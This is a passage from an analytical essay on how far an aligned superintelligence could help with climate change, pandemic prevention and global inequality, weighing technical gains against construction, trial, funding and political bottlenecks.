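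Smallpox shows that knowledge alone can be far from enough. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural infection was in 1977. For most of that time, the vaccine spoiled in hot climates and no organisation was trying to eliminate the disease everywhere. In the 1950s researchers developed a reliable way to freeze-dry the vaccine. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, with support from the United States and the Soviet Union. Health workers then found that they could often stop an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each case instead of the whole population.

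Two of those advances were ideas, and a superintelligence might have thought of both much earlier. Better ideas can therefore help with building and distribution as well as discovery. But a superintelligence would still have needed factories to make the vaccine and governments willing to let vaccinators in.

The bottleneck formula covers only the parts of a problem that take time, such as construction, where slow work delays the benefits. If a government whose consent is essential never gives it, the benefits may not arrive at all, however much time AI has saved on everything else.

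## Could an aligned superintelligence stop climate change?

A superintelligence could probably make clean energy much cheaper and find better ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. It would have less influence over how quickly countries build new equipment, scrap the old and agree on terms. That speed matters because each year of emissions adds to warming.

### Where the climate stands

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in its October 2026 report that people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 (summarised in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). UNEP projects that current policies will make the world 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). The International Energy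 Agency (IEA) expects at least 2.4°C of warming and thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 (Evans, *IEA*, 2026).

It is too early to be sure that emissions have peaked. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. But it projects that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

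Warming would continue even after a lasting peak in emissions, and cutting emissions to zero would roughly halt it but not reverse it. Once emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which has a cooling effect, but they would also absorb less and less heat from the air, which has a warming effect. These effects roughly cancel, so the temperature would stay near its peak for centuries unless people removed carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

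Warming therefore depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes causes 0.45°C of warming, so 0.1°C takes about 220 billion tonnes. Its likely range implies 160 to 370 billion tonnes for that 0.1°C.

UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That requires emissions to fall 45% by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Besides cutting emissions, people can remove carbon dioxide from the air, reflect some sunlight back into space or adapt to a warmer climate. A superintelligence could help with all of these, though more with some than others.

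### Cutting emissions

Solar and wind power are already cheap, and together with electric vehicles they meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Better technology could still make a large difference in storage. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and is used daily for 20 years adds about 1.4 cents to each kilowatt-hour it delivers, ignoring interest and losses. If the same battery stores solar power from summer for use in winter, it delivers its energy only once a year and adds $5 per kilowatt-hour. Seasonal storage would have to cost about $1 per kilowatt-hour of capacity to bring that down to 5 cents.

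A superintelligence might find a material that cheap. Google DeepMind's GNoME has already predicted more than two million crystal structures, as Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) note in *Green and intelligent*. But before a predicted crystal can be used in commercial batteries, someone has to make it, test it through thousands of charge cycles, and build a factory to produce it.

Fusion has a similar problem. Its fuel would cost very little, but fuel is a small part of the cost of electricity from today's nuclear plants. Fusion power will be cheap only if the reactors are cheap to build and last a long time. An AI could design them, but engineers would still need to expose the materials to intense radiation, perhaps for years, to learn how they wear out.

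New technology also has to compete with plants that already exist. Suppose a new clean plant can supply electricity for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction, and a new coal plant for 7 cents. Nobody would build the coal plant. But the owner of an old coal plant has already paid for construction and may need only 3 cents for fuel and upkeep, so the plant keeps running. If owners replace plants only when they wear out after 40 years, about three-quarters of the old plants are still running after a decade. Clean power that costs less than 3 cents could close them much sooner.

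Construction takes time even when everyone wants it. Data centre developers wait years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Better grid planning could reduce the need for new lines by getting more out of existing ones. An AI could prepare a permit application in minutes, but residents and courts would still need time to consider it.

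Some emissions don't come from energy. Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide even if the heat comes from clean energy. They need either a different cement or equipment that captures the gas at the chimney, and a superintelligence could probably improve both. Emissions from cattle are harder to cut because people like beef. Governments don't always agree even on cleaner energy. At November's UN climate talks, they failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35% of energy demand with electricity by 2035, although Evans reports that high oil prices are speeding up electrification.

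### What present AI could save, and what it uses

Stern and his co-authors estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 5–9% of the 2025 total. They considered how AI might make clean products in three sectors cheaper, more attractive or easier to get, then estimated how many people would switch, based on the adoption of earlier technologies.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | Main assumption |
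|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | AI gets up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Alternative proteins reach 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | More people share vehicles, and cheaper batteries help electric cars spread |

The power assumption looks generous. AI cannot make the wind blow harder, so most of the gain has to come from wasting less electricity, siting turbines better and avoiding breakdowns. If a grid leaves 5% of its available wind power unused, using all of it raises output by only about 5%. The high estimate for food requires alternative proteins to match the price of every kind of meat and dairy. Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, such as people travelling more because shared cars are cheap, and any use of AI that increases emissions, such as finding more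 oil.

The IEA gives a lower estimate in *AI and climate change*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*. It calculates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5% of the energy-related total. The agency warned that the effect "could be marginal if the necessary enabling conditions are not created", as quoted by the sustainability website illuminem. That warning still applies, since a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI in the IEA's survey of energy companies for its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

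Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA still expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of world demand, and to cause around 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. These figures include data centres that do no AI work. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put the 2035 emissions at up to 500 million tonnes if AI spreads rapidly. Either amount is much less than the possible savings of 1.4 billion tonnes, but those savings depend on what energy companies and their customers do, and the data centres are already running.

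AI could also raise emissions by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this growth could increase world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy, about 3% of final consumption, so the two effects might cancel out. The effect on the climate would then depend on how clean the additional energy was. These estimates don't cover a superintelligence, which might invent far better technology but could also cause much faster growth.

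### Removing carbon dioxide

Undoing 0.1°C of warming means removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, five years of emissions at the current rate. Trees can remove some of it, but they need land and can burn. Machines that filter the air avoid both problems but use a lot of energy, because only about 428 of every million molecules in the air are carbon dioxide.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for separating a gas from a mixture. Per mole of carbon dioxide, it is approximately:

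W = RT ln(1/x)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the share of molecules that are carbon dioxide. At 25°C, this gives about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 121 kilowatt-hours per tonne. The minimum rises slightly as a machine removes more of the gas from each batch of air, so 125 is a reasonable round number. Compressing the gas for underground storage takes additional energy.

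At the minimum of 125 kilowatt-hours per tonne, removing 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide takes 27,500 terawatt-hours. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Real machines need roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, much of it as heat. The table prices all energy as electricity.

| Energy per tonne | Total for 0.1°C | Years of 2025 world electricity use | Energy bill at 5 cents per kWh | At 1 cent |
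|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kWh (minimum) | 27,500 TWh | 1.0 | $1.4 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 500 kWh | 110,000 TWh | 3.8 | $5.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2,000 kWh (roughly today) | 440,000 TWh | 15 | $22 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

A common target for the full cost of air capture, including equipment, is $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At that price, lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C would cost $22 trillion, around a fifth of the world's annual economic output. Most air capture today costs several times as much.

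A superintelligence couldn't lower the minimum energy required, but most of the energy used now is above that minimum. Better materials could cut the energy from 2,000 to perhaps 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and automated factories could make both the machines and the solar panels that power them much cheaper. The project would still be huge, but it is physically possible. At 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, spread over 20 years, it would use 5,500 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of present electricity consumption.

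Other methods avoid separating pure carbon dioxide. Some crushed rocks react with the gas without any energy input, so energy is needed only to mine, grind and spread them. Each tonne of carbon dioxide can take one to several tonnes of rock, depending on the type. Removing 220 billion tonnes would mean moving hundreds of billions of tonnes of rock, while the world's coal mines produce about nine billion tonnes a year. Robots could do this work cheaply, though people living near the mines might object.

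Scale is the largest obstacle. The Global Carbon Project estimates that carbon removal methods other than planting trees and the like remove about two million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. Removing 220 billion tonnes in 20 years requires 11 billion a year, about 5,000 times as much. If capacity grew 1.75-fold every two years, like the self-copying factories that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, reaching that scale would take about 30 years. It could take less time if existing factories switched to making the removal machines, as car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

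UNEP's most ambitious scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, and UNEP doubts that the world can achieve it. As long as people emit more than they remove, removal only slows the warming. Someone also has to pay for it, since a company cannot sell clean air to each person who benefits.

### Reflecting sunlight

Cooling the planet directly would be far cheaper. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. We know this can work because volcanoes have done it. Mount Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by up to about 0.5°C over the following year or so.

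Reflecting enough sunlight to cool the Earth by 1°C would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, according to engineering estimates. Removing enough carbon dioxide for the same effect would cost about $220 trillion at $100 per tonne, enough to pay for sunlight reflection at $30 billion a year for more than 7,000 years. Reflection would also start cooling the planet within months.

Spraying reflective droplets into the stratosphere would not remove carbon dioxide, which would continue to make the oceans more acidic. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or political crisis stopped the flights after decades of use, much of the warming the droplets had offset would return within about ten years, far faster than farms and forests could adjust.

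A superintelligence could look for particles that do less damage to the ozone layer and predict the effects on rainfall more accurately. Testing those predictions would be difficult because the global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year. Clearly detecting the effect of a cautious trial that cooled the world by 0.05°C would take around 30 years of temperature measurements before the trial and 30 during it. Cooling of 0.5°C would show up almost at once, but an intervention that large would hardly be a trial. Satellites could detect the extra reflected sunlight much sooner, but they couldn't quickly establish whether the programme had changed the monsoon.

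Suppose the programme raises the chance of a monsoon failure in one country from 5% to 6% a year. When the monsoon next fails, there is a one-in-six chance that the programme caused it. The country's government might blame the programme anyway, and nobody could prove it wrong. An AI could help all sides agree in advance on a fair payment, such as a sixth of the damage after every failure, but only if they trusted its estimate and whoever controlled it.

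The low cost also makes agreement harder in one respect, because a single large country could pay to cool the whole planet, whereas no country can remove 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide alone. Countries that disagree about the right temperature, or worry about their rainfall, might treat this as an attack. An obedient superintelligence could help its operator begin without other countries' consent, while a representative one would have to wait for a decision on who may set the temperature and who may stop the programme.

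### Adapting to a warmer climate

Adaptation needs less international agreement, because a city can build its own sea wall. Google's FloodHub already uses AI to warn of river floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. Floods cause about $50 billion of damage a year, according to Stern and colleagues. A superintelligence could probably extend such warnings, breed crops that tolerate heat and identify the buildings most likely to fail.

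Warnings can get people out of their homes but cannot move the homes out of danger. Protecting a coastline takes years of construction, and a new crop variety needs several growing seasons of field trials. Air conditioning saves lives in heatwaves, and Evans reports that world demand for cooling will overtake demand for heating this year. But many of the people most exposed to heat cannot afford it, and cheaper machines and electricity would help them more than better forecasts. Some losses would remain, because no adaptation plan can replace a drowned island or bring back a coral reef.

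### Would it come too late?

On 4 November 2026, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argued in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that people should not count on AI for a rescue. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emissions must fall 18% by 2030 for the world to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe.
2. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so there is little reason to expect it in time, even if it could solve the problem.
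3. The race to build it uses more and more energy, most of the additional energy will come from fossil fuels, and this could bring irreversible climate change closer.

The third claim is much too strong for the next decade. They write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. The IEA's 3% covers all data centres and refers only to electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy that people consume. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for ten years would add 3.5 billion tonnes and warm the world by less than two thousandths of a degree. Even at 1.6 billion tonnes a year, the highest estimate in Stern's paper, ten years of emissions would add less than a hundredth of a degree.

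The claim becomes more plausible if the race is long. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year after 2030, it would match the world's current electricity consumption in the mid-2050s. At today's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, generating that much electricity would add around 0.06°C of warming per decade. Cleaner power would reduce this warming, so the damage depends on which power sources companies build to supply their data centres.

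The second claim depends on the forecasts. METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic came out the day after Hattiangadi and colleagues published their article. The assessment makes their view that expecting AGI soon is "baseless" harder to defend, though it does not show that AGI is near. Forecasts now range from the next year or two to about 2050 or later.

The table shows what difference this makes if carbon dioxide emissions stay at 43 billion tonnes a year until a superintelligence arrives, then fall steadily to zero. The starting point is about 1.43°C of warming at the end of 2026, inferred from the Global Carbon Project's estimate that 150 billion more tonnes would bring warming to 1.5°C. The calculation ignores changes in other gases, carbon removal and reflected sunlight.

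| Superintelligence arrives | Peak warming if emissions take 10 years to reach zero | If they take 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6°C | 1.8°C |
| 2050 | 2.0°C | 2.2°C |

If superintelligence arrived in 2030, it would be too late to meet the 18% target but early enough to keep warming below 2°C, even with a slow transition. If it arrived in 2050, it would probably be too late to stay below 2°C, though it could still prevent much of the warming that UNEP expects under current policies. Ten years is very fast for replacing the world's power stations, vehicles, furnaces and farms, so the 30-year column is the safer guide unless robots transform construction.

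Some damage occurs before temperatures peak. UNEP warns that each additional fraction of a degree, and each additional year above 1.5°C, raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents. A superintelligence that later lowered the temperature might not be able to restore them. Relying on a future fix therefore carries risks that are not in the table, even for someone who expects superintelligence soon.

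Cutting emissions now would also leave less carbon dioxide for a superintelligence to remove if it arrives late. Five years of emissions at the current rate come to more than 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and removing that much at $100 per tonne would cost over $20 trillion.

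## Could an aligned superintelligence prevent pandemics?

A superintelligence could probably stop many outbreaks from becoming pandemics and make the others much less deadly. Preventing pandemics requires far less construction than solving climate change, and most people want the protection. But the number of infections can double in a few days, so a delay of weeks can lead to many deaths. Inventing a vaccine accounted for very little of the delay in the COVID-19 pandemic.

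### Where the time went in 2020

The genetic sequence of the new coronavirus became public on 11 January 2020. Moderna and its partners at a US government laboratory finalised their vaccine's design two days later, according to a company statement reprinted in Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. They needed only the sequence to design it because the vaccine contains mRNA, a genetic instruction that makes a person's cells produce a protein from the virus. The table shows the vaccine's progress until the United States authorised it on 18 December.

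| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | 1% |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Checking the batch and preparing the trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials, for safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Phase 3 trial, for protection, and authorisation | 27 July–18 December | 144 | 42% |

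Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days, less than 1%. The campaign group Make Medicines Affordable reports that Inovio designed its vaccine even faster, three hours after receiving the sequence, but that vaccine never reached the market.

The two days of design followed years of earlier work. Researchers had already studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and had learned how to hold the key protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Design can be much harder for other viruses. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and still have no vaccine against it, so a superintelligence might save decades there.

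### Finding an outbreak early

If cases double every three and a half days, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier leaves a sixteenth as many cases to contain. Earlier detection can therefore help far more than faster vaccine design. In January 2020, Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus days before the sequence became public, and publishing it took longer than designing the vaccine.

Several AI tools already help with detection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes one called VISTA, which identifies animal viruses that are more likely to jump between species. Other tools look for unusual patterns in disease reports.

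A superintelligence could combine hospital records, sewage tests and travel data far better than people can, but somebody has to collect the data. If one person in 100,000 has a new virus, a clinic that tests 1,000 people at random has only a 1% chance of including a case. AI could improve those odds by suggesting whom to test, such as patients with unexplained pneumonia, and by designing cheaper tests. Test developers also need samples to check their products. In a 2025 assessment that the Secretariat helped conduct, more than 90% of those consulted called access to samples a critical constraint.

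### Designing vaccines and drugs

AI already helps with vaccine design. VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chooses strains for flu vaccines. In a comparison of ten past seasons, its choices beat those of the World Health Organization (WHO) in nine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, is building a platform that will connect data from virus surveillance, trials and regulators to find promising vaccine candidates sooner.

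The response to COVID-19 left more room for improvement in drugs than in vaccines. The US authorised Paxlovid, the first highly effective pill for the disease, a year after the first vaccines. A superintelligence might have designed a good antiviral in days, or had one ready before the pandemic.

The quickest success against Covid-19 in 2020 came from an old drug. British researchers began a large, simple trial of existing medicines in March, and by June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors already knew its side effects, and hospitals stocked it. AI could repeat this success by searching existing drugs more thoroughly, but only if one of them works against the new disease.

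### How long testing takes

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, shows that faster design does little to shorten the rest of the process. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target in late 2019 and to design the molecule. Its chief executive says the company's fastest projects take 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate for development, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

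In an encouraging early trial, patients on one dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial had taken the drug. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company expects to finish enrolment by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030, almost 11 years after it found the target.

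Recruitment should take about 26 months, which is most of the trial. Roughly 50 hospitals are taking part, and each enrols one patient about every four months. If an AI could find eligible patients in medical records and cut recruitment to six months, the results would arrive 20 months earlier. But each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment, unless researchers found a quicker way to measure whether the drug works.

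Vaccine trials in a pandemic recruit much faster, because most adults are eligible. Moderna planned to enrol 30,000 people and give them two doses 28 days apart, according to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*. The trial began on 27 July 2020, according to *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of the virus and its treatments. Researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. If 0.5% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month, a placebo group of 15,000 produces 75 cases a month and reaches 150 in two months. If lockdowns reduce the rate to 0.05%, reaching 150 cases takes 20 months.

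AI could place trial sites where it expects the disease to spread. A trial would also need fewer cases to show that a better vaccine works. If the first ten cases all occur in the placebo group, the vaccine almost certainly works, because a useless one would produce that result only about once in a thousand trials.

Testing a vaccine's safety takes more people. If a vaccine causes a serious side effect in one person in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to receive it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder that doctors recognised only after millions had received it.

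### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, a first treatment and a vaccine ready within 100 days after a pandemic threat is declared. The vaccine must have emergency authorisation and be ready for large-scale production. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, so the deadline would have been 9 May. Moderna's vaccine was still in Phase 1 trials on that date.

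The Secretariat, which tracks the mission, says the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Even if design, first-batch manufacture and preparation had taken no time in 2020, trials and authorisation would still have taken 277 days. With two doses 28 days apart and two weeks for immunity to build, 42 of the 100 days pass before researchers can properly measure protection.

Meeting the target therefore means doing most of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would need vaccines already tested against related viruses, trial sites ready to open, and agreements with regulators on what evidence they will accept. Factories would need to keep running between emergencies so they could switch products quickly.

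Funding for this preparation is shrinking. The Secretariat reports that research funding fell in 2024 by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases it had tracked before. In August 2025, the US government cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. AI could make research cheaper, but someone would still have to pay for trials and idle factories.

### Better candidates and vaccines made in advance

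Better drugs would need smaller trials, as Amodei argues, and they would also fail less often. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If a company tests three at once and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 27%. If each drug had a 50% chance of approval, that figure would rise to 88%.

This would greatly help with diseases where most candidates fail, but it would have saved little time with COVID-19 vaccines, because the leading mRNA vaccines worked on the first attempt.

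Preparing vaccines for whole virus families is a stronger reply. The Secretariat sees great value in using AI to build libraries of vaccine candidates between pandemics. Its scorecard covers 13 diseases from 11 virus families. If researchers had already tested a similar vaccine for safety and dose, they could skip most of the 133 days that Moderna spent on early trials. That would still leave about 209 days, so regulators would also have to accept evidence that is quicker to gather than a full Phase 3 trial.

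US regulators have previously authorised updated vaccines without human data on the new versions. In June 2022, they advised manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters for new variants. They authorised the new boosters two months later, based on tests in mice and human data from earlier versions. That was reasonable because hundreds of millions of people had already received nearly the same vaccine, but nobody has comparable data for most dangerous viruses.

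A superintelligence could choose which viruses to prepare for and might find one vaccine that protects against many related ones. It could start long before an outbreak, when there is time for a year-long trial. But trials can only partly test a vaccine before the disease is spreading. The Secretariat's latest scorecard lists only three vaccine candidates that moved to a later phase.

### Could simulation replace trials?

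If an AI could predict exactly what a vaccine does in people of different ages, with different genes and past infections, most trials would be unnecessary. Nobody understands the immune system well enough to calculate its behaviour from physics and chemistry, so the AI would have to learn much of it from data.

The most useful data would combine detailed measurements of people before and after vaccination with records of which of them later fell ill. Results from failed trials would also be useful, though companies often keep these private. In 2021, British researchers deliberately infected about three dozen young volunteers with the coronavirus and measured the infection daily. More studies like this could supply excellent data, but researchers would learn less about frail people, because it would be wrong to expose them to the same risk.

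A simulator would also need a record of correct predictions. If it predicted 20 new trials correctly in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. About 300 correct predictions in a row would bring that limit below 1%. Those trials would have to include many successes, since a program that always predicted failure would be right about nine times in ten. Rare side effects would be harder to predict, because there are few cases to learn from.

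Simulations could more plausibly replace some human testing than all of it. Researchers could use them to select doses, eliminate weak candidates and reduce the number of volunteers a trial needs. US regulators can already approve some treatments based on animal evidence when human trials would be unethical or impractical. Regulators might one day accept simulations in similar cases, then finish checking safety as the first people receive the vaccine.

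### Making and delivering enough doses

Giving eight billion people two doses of an mRNA vaccine would take 1.6 tonnes of mRNA at 100 micrograms per dose, the amount in Moderna's original COVID-19 vaccine. That is not much material, but factories also need pure ingredients, sterile vials and trained staff. Researchers already use machine learning to design mRNA that is more stable and easier to manufacture. A superintelligence might find a vaccine that worked at a tenth of the dose and needed no freezer. The same supply of mRNA would then make ten times as many doses, but factories would still have to fill the vials.

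The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. A year later, about 56% of the world's population had received at least one dose. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths this prevented, using a model of 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, then ran it again without vaccines.

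"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths that year, 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate based only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths was 14.4 million. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. They would probably have taken more precautions, so vaccines may have prevented fewer deaths than estimated, as well as some lockdowns.

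Watson and colleagues also estimated how many more deaths fairer vaccine distribution would have prevented. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. Meeting that target everywhere would have prevented 156,900 more deaths. Meeting the WHO's target of 40% in every country instead would have prevented 599,300 more, which would have raised the number of deaths prevented by only 3% worldwide but more than doubled it in low-income countries.

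*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* found a larger effect in a more ambitious scenario. It estimated that more than half of the COVID-19 deaths in 20 poorer countries could have been avoided if those countries had matched the daily vaccination rates of rich ones. Receiving the same number of doses earlier would have prevented 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country.

A superintelligence could help make vaccines plentiful and plan their delivery well. If there were enough for everyone within weeks, rich countries would have less reason to buy up the supply. During a shortage, however, it would matter more who controlled the system, because an obedient AI might help its own government get vaccines first.

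### Persuading people to accept a vaccine

Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune. The epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people are immune. If 30% refuse a vaccine that blocks 90% of infections, only 63% become immune, which is not enough. A perfect vaccine would raise this to 70% and stop the spread. If 40% refused, even a perfect vaccine could not stop the spread by itself, though it would still protect the people who took it.

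The Secretariat lists hesitancy and misinformation among the main barriers to vaccination. Chatbots already answer many people's questions about vaccines, and a superintelligence could do this more accurately and patiently. It might also produce vaccines with milder side effects, or a nasal spray for people who dislike needles. Some people would still refuse, and as with climate policy, a system that manipulated them into accepting would take away their choice in order to protect their health.

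### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they have not yet agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Countries can sign the agreement only after members adopt the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

Developing countries fear that they will hand over samples and genetic sequences, then wait for vaccines that rich countries have already bought. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the African countries call access to pathogens and a share of the benefits "two inseparable pillars". Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Nearly all the regional groups that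 spoke at September's talks emphasised contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

Nine rounds of talks had produced no deal by mid-November, though the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on sharing and access. Negotiators plan more rounds in January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing. Countries would then have to ratify the agreement.

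Better AI could make this bargain harder. If a company can design a vaccine from a sequence it finds online, the country that discovered the virus has less to bargain with. In response to a similar argument, Pakistan's negotiator said that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access. Countries that expect nothing in return may also publish sequences late, and a superintelligence can't start work on a virus it doesn't know about. It could propose terms and check whether each side kept them, but governments would still have to trust and accept those terms.

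### Clean air and far-ultraviolet light

Some defences need no knowledge of the pathogen. Ventilation and filters remove airborne viruses, and ultraviolet lamps disable them. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, penetrates much less deeply, so these lamps might be safe to use in occupied rooms. Researchers still need better evidence on the effects of years of exposure and of the ozone the lamps produce.

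A simple model gives the chance of infection in a shared room as P = 1 − e^(−k/A). A is the number of times clean air replaces the room's air each hour, including the equivalent from filters and lamps. k depends on the virus and how long people stay. If the risk is 20% with two air changes an hour, it falls to about 4% with twelve.

How much cleaner air slows an epidemic depends on where people catch the disease. Suppose each case would normally lead to three more, and cleaner air prevents five-sixths of infections in the buildings that have it. If 80% of infections happen in those buildings, each case leads to about one more, and the epidemic stops growing. If only half happen there, each case leads to 1.75 more. People also infect one another at home and at very close range, and cleaner air doesn't stop diseases spread by mosquitoes or sex.

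A superintelligence could design cheaper germicidal lamps and quieter air filters and work out where they would help most. Electricians would still have to install them in millions of buildings. This would be easier than negotiating a treaty because each owner could decide alone, but much of the benefit would go to people whom visitors to the building would otherwise infect later. Most owners would therefore install too little equipment without subsidies or building rules.

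### The danger may come before the protection

AI that helps design medicines could also help someone cause a pandemic deliberately. The Secretariat cites recent assessments in which almost one in four of the most advanced biological AI tools raised immediate concerns about misuse. Those assessments counted more than 1,100 biological AI systems in 76 countries, so no single government can control them all. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released general-purpose models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help people with little training make biological weapons.

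These assessments do not show that AI alone can cause a pandemic. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of the evidence comes from tests of the information models can provide, rather than of what people manage to do with it. But AI could increase the danger years before it delivers much protection, because defenders have to prove that a vaccine is safe, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while attackers do not need anyone's approval.

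The total risk depends heavily on how long that period lasts. If AI raised the chance of an engineered pandemic from 0.2% to 1% a year, the risk over ten years would rise from about 2% to almost 10%. If good defences arrived after three years, the risk up to then would be about 3%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly chance.

An aligned superintelligence might not end the danger of pandemics. A system that obeyed any operator would also obey one who wanted to start a pandemic, so it would have to refuse some requests, and its developers would have to stop people from removing that safeguard. It could help screen orders for synthetic DNA and detect an attack early, but only where companies and governments gave it access. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks don't require superintelligence, so people could put them in place before the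 risk grows.

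## Could an aligned superintelligence reduce inequality?

A superintelligence could probably make the world rich enough to end extreme poverty at little cost. It could also widen the gaps between people who own companies and people who live on wages, and between rich and poor countries. All of this could happen at once if the poorest people became richer but others gained even more.

### Poverty and inequality today

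The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. According to *Poverty*, the World Bank's overview, their number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, largely because of economic growth in East and South Asia. But progress has stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that one person in ten is extremely poor, the same share as in 2019, and projects that the number will be higher in 2030 than today if growth stays as slow as in the past decade. By then, 87% of them will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or war-torn places, or both. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, lives on less than $8.30 a day.

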